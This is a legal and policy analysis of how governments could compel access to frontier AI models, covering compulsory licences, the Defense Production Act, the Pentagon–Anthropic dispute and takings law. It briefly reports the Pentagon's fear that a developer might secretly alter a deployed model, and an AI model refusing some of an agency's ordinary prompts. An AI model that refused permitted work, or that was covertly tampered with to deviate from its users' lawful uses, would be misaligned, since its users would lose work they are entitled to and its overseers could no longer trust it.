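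Copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, although *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no settled precedent. If weights are unprotected, an agency that already holds them wouldn't need a copyright licence to use them, though it might face other legal claims. The lack of copyright protection wouldn't help an agency obtain weights it doesn't have.

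Section 1498 doesn't mention trade secrets. An owner whose secrets the government used might have a separate constitutional claim for compensation, but section 1498 doesn't require an owner to disclose a secret.

Section 1498 would matter more if another law required developers to hand over the files. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a complete model for testing, and it does not explicitly limit how the department could use the model later. Section 1498 would then prevent the developer from using patents or copyright to stop the department running the model for other government work. The developer could still argue that the department had taken its trade secrets or gone beyond the bill's purposes. Although neither law looks like a compulsory licence by itself, together they would come close to one for a working frontier model.

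### The Atomic Energy Act

Congress has written a compulsory licence for a single strategic technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, and Congress worried that the few contractors with access to classified information would use their head start to form a monopoly. The Act therefore let the Atomic Energy Commission compel them to license their patents.

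The text on govinfo sets out two routes. The commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" after offering the owner a hearing, but only if it found that the invention was of primary importance to atomic energy and that licensing it was of primary importance to the Act's aims. It could then use the invention itself and license it to others whose authorised nuclear work depended on it.

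A company that held or had applied for a nuclear permit could also ask the commission directly for a patent licence. It had to describe its attempts to get one from the owner and the effects of not having one. The commission had 30 days to send the application to the owner and 60 days to hold a hearing. It could grant the licence only if the invention, the licence and the company's work were all of primary importance, and if the owner had not offered reasonable terms. The owner received a reasonable royalty, which the commission set if the two sides couldn't agree. Courts could enforce payment but could not stop the licensed use.

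A legislator could easily adapt this for AI, and a hearing within 60 days would be soon enough to be useful for models that stay current for several months. However, the Act covers only patents applied for before September 1, 1979. Congress extended that deadline four times, by five years each time, and then stopped. The patents expired long ago, so the provision is now useful only as a template.

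The Atomic Energy Act's patent provisions addressed an easier problem. In 1954 the government controlled much of the secret nuclear knowledge and could share it with the companies it licensed. In AI the companies hold the secrets, so a law that copied those provisions would not give the government the knowledge it lacks.

### The European Union's crisis licence

The EU adopted a more modern scheme, Regulation 2025/2645, in December 2025. It took effect on January 19, 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*. Member states already had compulsory patent licences, but each applied in only one country, which made them awkward for products manufactured in several. The European Parliament's *Compulsory licensing of patents in crisis situations* (2025) explains that the new regulation creates a Union-wide licence to supply essential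 products in a crisis.

The Council of the European Union's *compulsory licensing for crisis management* (2025) contains the negotiators' final compromise, which sets out the procedure in detail. The EU must already have activated one of a short list of emergency modes, which cover public health and serious disruption of the internal market. The European Commission publishes a notice, and an advisory body gives a non-binding opinion. Owners can comment throughout and can end the process by agreeing a voluntary licence. The Commission may impose a licence only as a last resort.

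The licence expires automatically when the emergency mode ends. The Commission sets the payment, considering the economic value of the use and any public money that helped to develop the invention. An explanatory recital also lists the licensee's expected revenue, the price that willing parties might have agreed, and how much of its research costs the owner has recovered. The Court of Justice can review the result. If the licence covered a patent application that the patent office later refuses, the owner has to refund the money.

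These rules fit AI models poorly. They cover patents, published patent applications and a few related rights, but do not affect copyright law. They exclude defence products. They are also designed for physical goods. The licence must state the maximum number of products, and the licensee must label them and, where feasible, give them distinctive packaging, colouring or shape. It is unclear how a maximum number of products would apply to a hospital chatbot.

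Under recital 13 of the adopted regulation, quoted by ECTA (2026), an association of intellectual property practitioners, nobody has to reveal undisclosed know-how or technological information protected as a trade secret. ECTA notes that recitals aren't binding, but the compromise text has the same rule in Article 2(3), which is binding. The compromise text also provides fines of up to €300,000 for a licensee that breaks the rules, but no equivalent fine for an owner who withholds know-how.

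### How much of an AI system each law covers

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide AI into computing power, data, source code, weights and system prompts. The table applies the four laws to similar parts and adds secret know-how.

| Part | TRIPS Article 31 | Section 1498 | Atomic Energy Act | EU crisis licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patented techniques | Yes | Yes | Nuclear inventions only, filed before September 1979 | Yes, in a declared emergency |
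| Source code and prompts | No | Yes, where copyright applies | No | No |
| Weights | Only patents on making or running them | The same, plus any copyright | No | Only patents on making or running them |
| Training data | No | Copyrighted works | No | No |
| Chips | Patents, for limited purposes | Patents and protected layouts | No | Patents, in a declared emergency |
| Secret know-how | No | No | No | No |

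A "yes" in the table means only that the owner loses its right to object. None of these laws makes the owner hand over any files, and a licence to use chip patents doesn't provide the factory needed to make the chips.

### Why vaccine patents were not enough

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a fairly clear test of whether permission to use patents is enough without the know-how to make the product. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its vaccine patents during the pandemic, which amounted to a free licence for everyone. No other manufacturer brought a copy to market during the emergency. In early 2022 Afrigen, a South African company working with the World Health Organization (WHO), made laboratory batches of a similar vaccine from public information, without Moderna's help. Published information was therefore enough to get a skilled team started, but producing millions of reliable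 doses is much harder than making a vaccine in a laboratory.

Gurgula and McDonagh explain why a manufacturer can learn so little from the patents on modern biological medicines. Dozens of patents may cover a single product, and each can properly describe its own invention without showing how to combine it with the others. The originator keeps the production process, cell lines and other materials secret. If the British government licensed the patents to another producer, the originator could defeat the licence by refusing to share what it had kept secret.

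In *Compelling Trade Secret Sharing*, Levine and Sarnoff distinguish know-how, which people can write down fairly easily, from "show-how", which they can pass on effectively only by demonstration, such as in-house training. They also point out that knowledge of what doesn't work can be a trade secret. An AI developer has plenty of this knowledge, because its engineers learn things from every failed training run that a competitor would have to pay to discover.

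An AI developer can copy a model's weights in minutes, while a vaccine maker can't transfer a working factory that quickly. Forced sharing would therefore work better for reproducing a current AI model than for reproducing a vaccine. For building the next model, it would probably work about as badly as it would for a vaccine, because that work depends on the engineers' unwritten knowledge.

### Proposals to compel the transfer of secrets

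Gurgula and McDonagh propose that Britain create a compulsory licence for trade secrets. It could accompany a patent licence or stand alone, for example after the patents had expired. The authority granting the licence would define exactly what the owner must transfer, including samples of the product. The recipient would have to keep the material confidential, use it only for the approved purpose and pay fair compensation. Gurgula and McDonagh borrow these terms from the technology transfer agreements that companies already sign voluntarily, so courts and lawyers would recognise them.

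Levine and Sarnoff argue that American authorities already have relevant powers under the Defense Production Act, antitrust law and health law. According to Gurgula and McDonagh, Levine and Sarnoff also want an explicit emergency exception in federal trade secret law. A government could avoid some of the legal difficulty by making future sharing a condition of its research funding. That would give it little leverage over privately funded AI companies, although a condition in a large government contract might have a similar effect.

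Europe's Data Act is a small working example. It makes companies share certain data with approved recipients, even when the data includes trade secrets, provided the recipients keep them secret. Gurgula and McDonagh cite the legal scholar Tanya Aplin, who describes this as akin to a compulsory licence. The Act mainly covers data from connected products such as cars and machinery, and a car's engine readings are much less valuable than a frontier model.

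Vaccine makers objected that shortages of materials and trained staff limited production more than secrecy did, and that sending their experts to teach competitors would slow their own factories. The same objection applies to AI, where a developer has few people who can run a frontier training project. Levine and Sarnoff concede that unwritten knowledge is much harder to compel, both legally and practically. Officials can't easily tell whether an unwilling engineer is teaching well, though they can check that a file has arrived.

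Secrecy is also harder to restore than a patent right. When a compulsory patent licence ends, the licensee must stop using the invention and the owner is roughly back where it started, but someone who licensed a trade secret still knows it after the licence ends. Confidentiality terms help, and a pharmaceutical company has a reasonable chance of spotting a rival that breaks them, because the rival needs a factory and marketing approval. Someone running a copied model on private servers needs neither, so this objection to compulsory licensing of trade secrets is stronger for AI than it was for vaccines.

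Whether international law allows governments to compel the sharing of trade secrets is disputed. *Into Uncharted Waters*, an article on trade secrets and AI, finds that TRIPS has no clear framework of exceptions for trade secrets, though it has detailed provisions for patents and copyright. Levine and Sarnoff conclude that TRIPS does not prohibit compelled sharing, at least to protect public health. They think governments should normally pay for it, though they don't believe international law requires payment in a health emergency. A government that wanted model weights for cyber defence would need to extend their argument beyond public health, and one that wanted the weights to help a domestic competitor would have to extend it much further.

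Politicians have so far been unwilling to compel transfer even for vaccines. Negotiators discussed doing so at length for both the EU regulation and the WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, but according to Gurgula and McDonagh, neither final text includes the power. If governments would not adopt it shortly after a pandemic, for a fairly sympathetic use, they seem unlikely to adopt it for AI without a comparable shock.

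### Who would receive a licence to AI

Many proposals that mention AI and compulsory licensing, including India's plan for training data, would make AI companies the licensees. Plagiarism Today reports that a study for the European Parliament recommended a scheme similar to India's at almost the same time, because voluntary licensing would be too burdensome. An article in ProMarket proposes a "compulsory access license" to stop a few companies from locking up the content needed for training. Merritt (2023) combines legal recognition of AI as an inventor with compulsory licensing, so the licences would cover what the AI invents but not the AI itself.

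Proposals aimed at the models would mostly require providers to serve customers fairly. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, worry that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to startups while competing with them. They would bar those companies from using price, speed or quality of service to hold back those startups. *AI Neutrality* (2026), published by Vanderbilt University, where Ramzanali works, makes a related proposal for the market in foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications.

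*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) is more selective. It proposes duties that would apply only to providers that observable evidence showed had become gatekeepers. These providers would have to offer equal quality of service, be open about how they route requests, and deal with customers on terms modelled on the "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms used to license patents in technical standards. The duties would benefit businesses that build on the model.

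These rules would require a developer to serve its customers through an API, but not to give them a copy of the model to modify. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes model hubs where businesses can often download such copies. An API rule might help a startup stay in business, but a government that already has an API account would gain very little from it unless the provider had been planning to end that government's access.

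*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring developers to release a scaled-down version of each frontier model after a specified delay. The smaller model would be trained in a similar way and capped at a small fraction of the frontier model's size. The paper argues that findings from small models transfer reliably to larger ones, so outsiders could do useful safety research without the frontier weights. Of the proposals, this one would probably cost developers the least, but it wouldn't help an agency that wanted to run the frontier model or an investigator who needed the exact version involved in an accident.

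The online essay's proposal comes closest to a compulsory licence of the frontier technology itself. Organisations approved by a regulator would share code and knowledge, with qualified developers as the recipients. None of these proposals would make the government the licensee of a private company's weights.

### Antitrust orders

A competition authority could also force access as a remedy for abuse of market power, as the European Commission has done with trade secrets. In 2004 it ordered Microsoft to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their servers work properly with Windows. Microsoft objected that the information was valuable and secret, but the EU's General Court upheld the order in 2007. The Commission later fined the company €899 million for charging too much for the information, and the court reduced the fine to €860 million. The rivals received specifications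 for connecting to Windows but no right to sell Windows itself.

An order for model weights would go much further, because the rivals would receive the product itself. It is also unclear how strict European courts would be about a refusal to provide access to a general-purpose model. In the United States, a competitor might argue that a frontier model is an "essential facility", something it cannot do without and cannot reasonably duplicate. But several companies offer comparable frontier models, so a court would have good reason to ask why the competitor couldn't use a different one. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that antitrust principles may invalidate anticompetitive terms of use. Invalidating such a term would not give customers a copy of the weights.

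Barnett (2026) opposes antitrust intervention at this stage, arguing that large platforms face significant competition from one another and from specialised developers, and that their scale brings economic benefits. Barnett also favours stronger enforcement of intellectual property rights, at least to support the production of creative content. The case for compulsory licensing would be stronger if the number of frontier developers fell to one or two, and a law written now could require licensing only if that happened.

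### Evidence on innovation

The main economic worry about compulsory licensing is that companies will invent less if others can use their inventions. Evidence from two historical episodes suggests that compulsory licensing can increase innovation, although both involved patents.

Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena (2012) studied German chemical patents that the United States confiscated during and after the First World War and then licensed to American firms. Using nearly 130,000 patents, they compared 336 narrow technical fields in which firms received at least one such licence with thousands of similar fields without one. Domestic invention rose by about 20 percent more in the licensed fields. The gains took years to build up and were strongest in the 1930s. The comparison can't rule out that firms chose licences in fields that were about to grow anyway, though Moser and Voena test for this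 in several ways.

In the best-known success of compulsory patent licensing, American firms could use German chemical patents but struggled to obtain the know-how to apply them. They took a long time to learn German chemistry, and DuPont, which wanted to make German dyes, recruited chemists from Bayer to supply what the patents had left out.

Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Moser (2017) later studied the German side and found that patenting in Germany rose by about 28 percent in the fields that the Americans had licensed. Competition may have pushed patent owners to develop something new. The finding is evidence against the simple fear that compulsory licensing makes owners stop inventing.

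Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) studied the 1956 settlement of an American antitrust case against the Bell System, the telephone monopoly that ran Bell Labs. The settlement required Bell to license all its existing patents, about 7,800, without royalties. The researchers compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited otherwise similar patents owned by other firms. Citations of Bell's patents rose by about 17 percent more than citations of the similar patents, mostly because of young and small companies.

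The increase came only outside telecommunications. Bell kept its monopoly of the telephone network, so a company that invented better telephone equipment had almost nobody to sell it to. The same could happen in AI. A startup with licensed weights would still need chips, data centres and customers, and a few large companies control much of the computing power. A licence might therefore do more for hospitals or robot makers that adapt a model to their own use than for a new competitor to OpenAI.

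### Why the results may not carry over to weights

Patents are public. American chemists could read the German patents before 1917, and engineers could read Bell's before 1956, so licensing mainly removed the threat of a lawsuit. The Bell settlement also required the company to give licensees technical information for a reasonable charge, but it dealt mainly with patents. Because frontier model weights are secret, a licensing law would have to force companies to disclose them, and none of these studies measures how companies respond to forced disclosure.

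Companies could respond by investing less or hiding more. A developer that expected to lose its weights might split a model across several systems, write less down, or move its best work to another country. The German and American patent owners could do little of this, because the authorities licensed inventions they had already made and published. Governments could take AI developers by surprise in this way only once. After that, investors would price the risk of another licence into funding for training runs, and a frontier run costs far more than most patented inventions did.

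Another difference is that the gains from the German patents took about a decade to appear in full, whereas a frontier model loses much of its value within months. If an American agency took a year to decide on a licence, the licensee might receive a model no better than those already available for free. A quick decision would give the licensee a more valuable model, but would further reduce the developer's chance to recover its costs. The fee would have to be correspondingly high, and nobody has much experience of setting one. The usual method is to look at what similar licences cost, but frontier developers rarely sell their weights.

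The benefits may also be larger than the patent studies found, because a licensee with working weights can adapt them within a week, without the decade of learning that chemical patents required. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, already support a large amount of research and many small businesses. Their success is good evidence that outsiders can build on weights. But because their developers chose to publish them, usually for commercial reasons, it is weak evidence about whether a company would keep paying to train frontier models it expected to lose control of.

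## Compelled supply under emergency and procurement law

A compulsory licence stops the owner from objecting but doesn't give the government a copy of the model. An agency that only wants to use the model could instead make the developer supply it. The developer or a cloud company would then run the model, so the agency wouldn't need the source code. In the United States, the main emergency power for this is the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026.

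### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. Four of its seven original titles have lapsed, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Of the three that remain, Titles I and VII contain the powers of compulsion. Title III funds new industrial capacity through subsidies, loans and purchase commitments, so it is of little use against an unwilling supplier.

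The mildest of Title I's three powers is the priority order, which puts a government contract ahead of a company's other work. An agency rates the contract DO or DX. Both ratings take priority over unrated orders, and DX takes priority over DO. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, says agencies routinely use priority orders for defence purchases, including software.

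The president can also make a company accept and perform a contract if he finds the company capable of performing it. The third power, allocation, is much broader. It lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration metals such as copper and aluminium.

The government has rarely used its allocation power in recent decades. The Institute for Law & AI states that no administration has used it since the Cold War, while Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic as a use. Rozenshtein is probably right, since the government restricted mask exports in April 2020 through an allocation order. But restricting mask exports is very different from setting the terms on which a company supplies an AI model.

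Title VII is mainly useful for gathering information, which section 705 lets the president obtain "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used this power to survey industries that matter to defence, and it last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. President Biden's 2023 order used the power more aggressively. Besides the reports on weights, developers had to provide ongoing reports on their training and safety tests, whereas earlier surveys had collected information only once. Republican politicians and some industry groups doubted that this was lawful, although the institute thought their published arguments were weak.

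Congress had last extended the Act through September 2026. President Trump still invoked it on October 22 of that year to expand oil production and refining, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The same day, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described new money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

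Congress therefore seems to have renewed the Act in some form. However, both reports concern purchasing and finance, so they are only indirect evidence about Title I's powers of compulsion. An official drafting an order to an AI company would first need to check that Congress had left Title I unchanged.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, most of which neither side contests. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. The terms for the Pentagon were looser than the public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of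 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" terms.

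Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence business. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implied that the company was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied that its product was essential.

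### What the Pentagon could demand

Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that the Act's reach depends on what the government demands, and that the legal basis weakens the more a demand looks like an order for something new. Some agencies believe they can require a company to accept a contract for a product it doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and that it didn't.

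The regulations partly support Baker. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine also helps a company resisting an order, because it makes courts sceptical when officials claim vast powers under ambiguous laws. The government's answer is that the Defense Production Act, unlike many other laws, plainly exists to let the president direct industry.

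#### Priority access to the existing service

If the government demanded only priority, Anthropic would have to process the Pentagon's requests before those of other customers, using the same model on the same terms, and would have little basis for objecting. The Pentagon never needed to ask for this priority. It would matter in a crisis, when a developer might not have enough chips for everyone, but it would leave the two disputed restrictions in place.

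#### Service without the contractual limits

The Pentagon demanded Claude without the restrictions. The government could argue that this is the same product, with the same weights, sold on different terms. The regulations let a company reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override that. The government could also rely on allocation, which expressly lets the president set conditions.

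Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no version of Claude without them. On that view, the government would be ordering a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Charlie Bullock, who has also studied how the Act applies to AI, doesn't consider either side's case "a slam dunk".

Evidence from the later lawsuit helps the government somewhat on this point. The usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model, so removing the policy would not have changed the model's weights. Anthropic could still point out that it had tested Claude and judged it unfit for these uses, much as a manufacturer might refuse to certify an engine for a heavier aircraft.

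#### A retrained model

Besides contract terms, training also limits how a model can be used, because it teaches the model to refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, found that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. A promise of "all lawful uses" would probably not have stopped the refusals by itself.

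If a company refused to cooperate, the government might try to order it to retrain the model, citing the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology. The company would have the better argument, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a different contract does.

Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, finding that it would give the government a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that fills gaps in courts' procedures, so the Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger starting point. An order to retrain a model would also raise free-speech objections that an order for aluminium does not.

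### Whether the Act could compel delivery of weights

An order to hand over weights raises a different problem, and how to resolve it probably depends on how the developer already does business. Undisputed evidence shows that Anthropic's role in deploying Claude on Pentagon systems ended once it had provided the model to the department or a main contractor, after which it could not view the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A working copy was evidently running on computers outside Anthropic's control, but officials were not necessarily free to extract or examine the weights.

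If a developer already delivers models this way, the government could describe another copy for another secure network as an existing product. A developer that sells access only through its own API has never supplied its weights to a customer, so the regulations would normally let it refuse to do so.

The government's strongest argument would again rest on allocation. The Act's definition of "materials" includes technical information that goes with a product, and officials might say this covers weights. The developer could answer that the weights are the product itself. It could also point out that the original law let the government requisition property under a separate title, which Congress let lapse in 1953. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the remaining powers were not meant for seizing a company's most valuable asset.

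Section 705, another possible route, lets officials demand reports and inspect records and property, but only to administer or enforce the Act. Officials might use it to examine a model and check whether the company had obeyed a supply order. It would be a weak basis for keeping and using a copy of the model.

An agency might not need to win this argument, because a dedicated service in a secure cloud would let it do nearly everything a user normally wants to do. The agency would need the weights mainly to alter the model, run it on an isolated network that the developer would not supply, or keep it running after the developer had failed.

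### The designation and the court rulings

Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon carried out its other threat instead of invoking the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided what the Act could have compelled the company to supply. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but that the company would keep serving the Pentagon during those six months.

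The formal designation followed on March 3 under two procurement statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, gives agencies a similar power. Anthropic had to challenge the use of each statute in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused section 3252, which covers sabotage by an "adversary". The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After evidence showed that it couldn't, the government warned instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

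The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also stressed the Pentagon's conduct. Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed the company the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The email supports Judge Lin's view that the designation was a punishment, but it is also consistent with the Pentagon using the designation to get better terms.

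The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the other designation. It also questioned whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 it upheld the designation, two to one.

The majority held that section 4713 does not require bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling, and "deny" to mean declining to allow. This let them find a supply chain risk in Anthropic's conduct, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading,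 a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern is fair. A vendor that openly negotiates a limit on use behaves very differently from one that hides a flaw in its product. The best argument for the Pentagon is practical. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, argues that a military can't plan properly if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a strong reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for treating the first as a potential saboteur.

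On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse's evidence is suggestive but limited to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Anthropic's victory in California does not cancel the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld, because the two rulings concern different statutes.

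A designation doesn't give the government access to a model, but the threat of one can put strong pressure on a developer. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. By late February, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work. They may have had no objection to the terms, so their agreement doesn't prove that the threats worked. But any developer that now wants to refuse has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

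### What ordinary contracts secure

Most agencies get AI by buying it, and a good contract can secure much of what the Pentagon threatened to compel. Under an "any lawful use" term, legislation limits how the government uses the system, instead of the vendor's policy. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a contract clause that would require a licence for any lawful government purpose. Such terms matter most where the law sets few limits, and Rozenshtein blames the whole dispute on Congress's failure to set rules for military AI.

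Permission to use a model doesn't include a right to its code or weights. Under the Pentagon's long-standing rules for software made specially for the government, those rights depend mainly on who paid for development.

| Who paid | What the government may normally do |
|---|---|
| The government alone | Use, change and share the software for any purpose |
| Both | Use and share it for government purposes, usually for five years, and then for any purpose |
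| The contractor alone | Use it internally, with strict limits on copying and sharing |

Developers build frontier models with private money and sell them commercially. For commercial software, the Pentagon normally takes the licence the vendor offers the public, unless the two sides negotiate different terms. Under its rules, it also should not require vendors to hand over technical information they don't customarily provide to the public. A frontier developer would have a strong case that this protection covers its training code and weights.

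Two kinds of contract clause let the Pentagon obtain software later. A deferred delivery clause lets officials demand items the contract lists for deferred delivery, either during the contract or for two years after the work ends. A deferred ordering clause lets them ask for software the contract didn't list, usually for up to three years, if the contractor produced it while performing the contract. The government pays the cost of preparing and delivering it. Both clauses work a little like escrow, except that the contractor keeps the files until delivery, so the government has no protection if the contractor loses or deletes them.

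Deferred ordering would be most useful for a model that a contractor had adapted with government money. It would not normally cover the underlying model, which the developer had trained earlier for general use. Even the adapted weights could be disputed, because the Pentagon's definition of software includes code and related material needed to recreate a program but excludes databases. A buyer should therefore list the weights by name, along with the version, the serving software and the conditions for delivery.

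In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* notes that the Anthropic dispute began within five months and argues that the department's strategy had become conflicted. Contractors may well respond by charging more for broad rights and by putting more of their conditions in writing before they themselves become hard to replace.

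### What a user agency gains, and what a regulator doesn't

For an agency that needs a model quickly, compelled supply has advantages over a licence or a deposit. The developer already has the chips, software and staff, so the agency can start work without learning to run the model, and a contract can include support. A developer that sues would probably have to supply the service under protest while it sought an urgent court order, because disobeying the Act can be a crime.

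Compelled supply works less well over time because a deployed Claude model does not update itself, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. An agency that compelled the supply of one version would soon want the next. The government showed this in April, when it was discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new Mythos model while defending the designation in court. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using the model.

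Relying on an unwilling supplier is also risky. The Pentagon told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral views. Judge Lin found no good evidence for this, but the fear would be more reasonable if a company were forced to build something it opposed. More likely, the company would do what the order said while its best engineers worked on something else, and officials would find it hard to prove that the model could have been better.

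A safety regulator would gain very little from the same order, because it would receive a service, which by itself means black-box access. Before deploying a Claude model, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it by sending it realistic prompts and comparing the answers with those of other models and people. These tests can show whether the model is good at a job, but they do not give investigators the training data, development records or internal computations that might explain a dangerous answer.

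The purposes of compelled supply and safety regulation also conflict. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what Claude could be used for, whereas a safety regulator might want more. An agency that depends on a model for urgent work has a reason to avoid finding out that the model should be withdrawn.

Other parts of the Act would be more useful to a regulator. A priority order to a cloud company could quickly secure the chips for a large set of tests, though the regulator would still need the developer to provide the model. Section 705 could require developers to report test results and security measures, as it did under Biden, but those reports would depend heavily on the developer's honesty unless officials could check them. Because the Act's purpose is defence production, a regulator that wanted routine inspections of every frontier model would be safer asking Congress for that power directly.

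## Compensation, secrecy, speech and trade rules that limit compelled access

Congress could give a regulator clearer powers than the Defense Production Act does, but those powers would still be limited. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, protects speech and restricts searches. Trade agreements also restrict some demands for source code. Confidential inspection conflicts least with these rules, while giving a model's weights to a competitor or publishing them conflicts most.

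### Trade secrets as property

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the leading decision on trade secrets and the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Before selling a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data. It sued after Congress allowed the EPA to publish much of this data and to rely on it when assessing competitors' products.

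The court held that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property, as Missouri's did. An owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, as with physical property. The owner's central right is to exclude others. Once others are allowed to use the secret, the owner has lost the property, even if the information is still useful to the owner.

Secret model weights should qualify as trade secrets, since they are valuable mainly because competitors don't have them. Musser (2026) points out in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that patents may have less constitutional protection than trade secrets. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that a patent owner could not bring a constitutional claim over the government's infringement, so the owner was left with the payment that section 1498 provides. Although trade secrecy is easily lost,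 it may therefore give a developer its best constitutional claim against the government.

### How notice changes the claim

The U.S. Supreme Court divided Monsanto's data by the date the company submitted it. Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law did not address how the EPA could use or disclose test data, so Monsanto had no guarantee of secrecy to rely on and no claim. From then until September 30, 1978, companies could mark their trade secrets, and the law guaranteed that the EPA would not publish them or use them to assess a competitor's product. Breaking that guarantee would be a taking unless Monsanto received adequate compensation. After that period, companies knew from the law how the EPA would use their data, so a company that submitted data anyway had no claim when the EPA used it that way.

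The same reasoning gives rough answers for a compulsory deposit of weights, including when the government later wants to run the model for its own work or license it to a competitor.

| When the developer hands over the weights | The developer's claim for payment |
|---|---|
| Before any deposit law, with an official promise of secrecy and limited use | Strong |
| Under a law that doesn't mention secrecy or later use | Weak |
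| Under a law that limits use to safety testing | Strong |
| Under a law that openly allows the later use | Weak, if the deposit is a fair condition of selling the model |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which has no trade secret clause, falls in the second row. The omission might help the government in court, but would give developers another reason to resist. Musser suggests that legislators avoid promising continued secrecy if they may later want to publish what they collect. That advice suits a disclosure law better than escrow, because developers are unlikely to trust a custodian that won't promise secrecy. A legislature could still widen the release conditions after developers had deposited their models, but if the original law had promised secrecy and limited use, the government would probably have to pay them.

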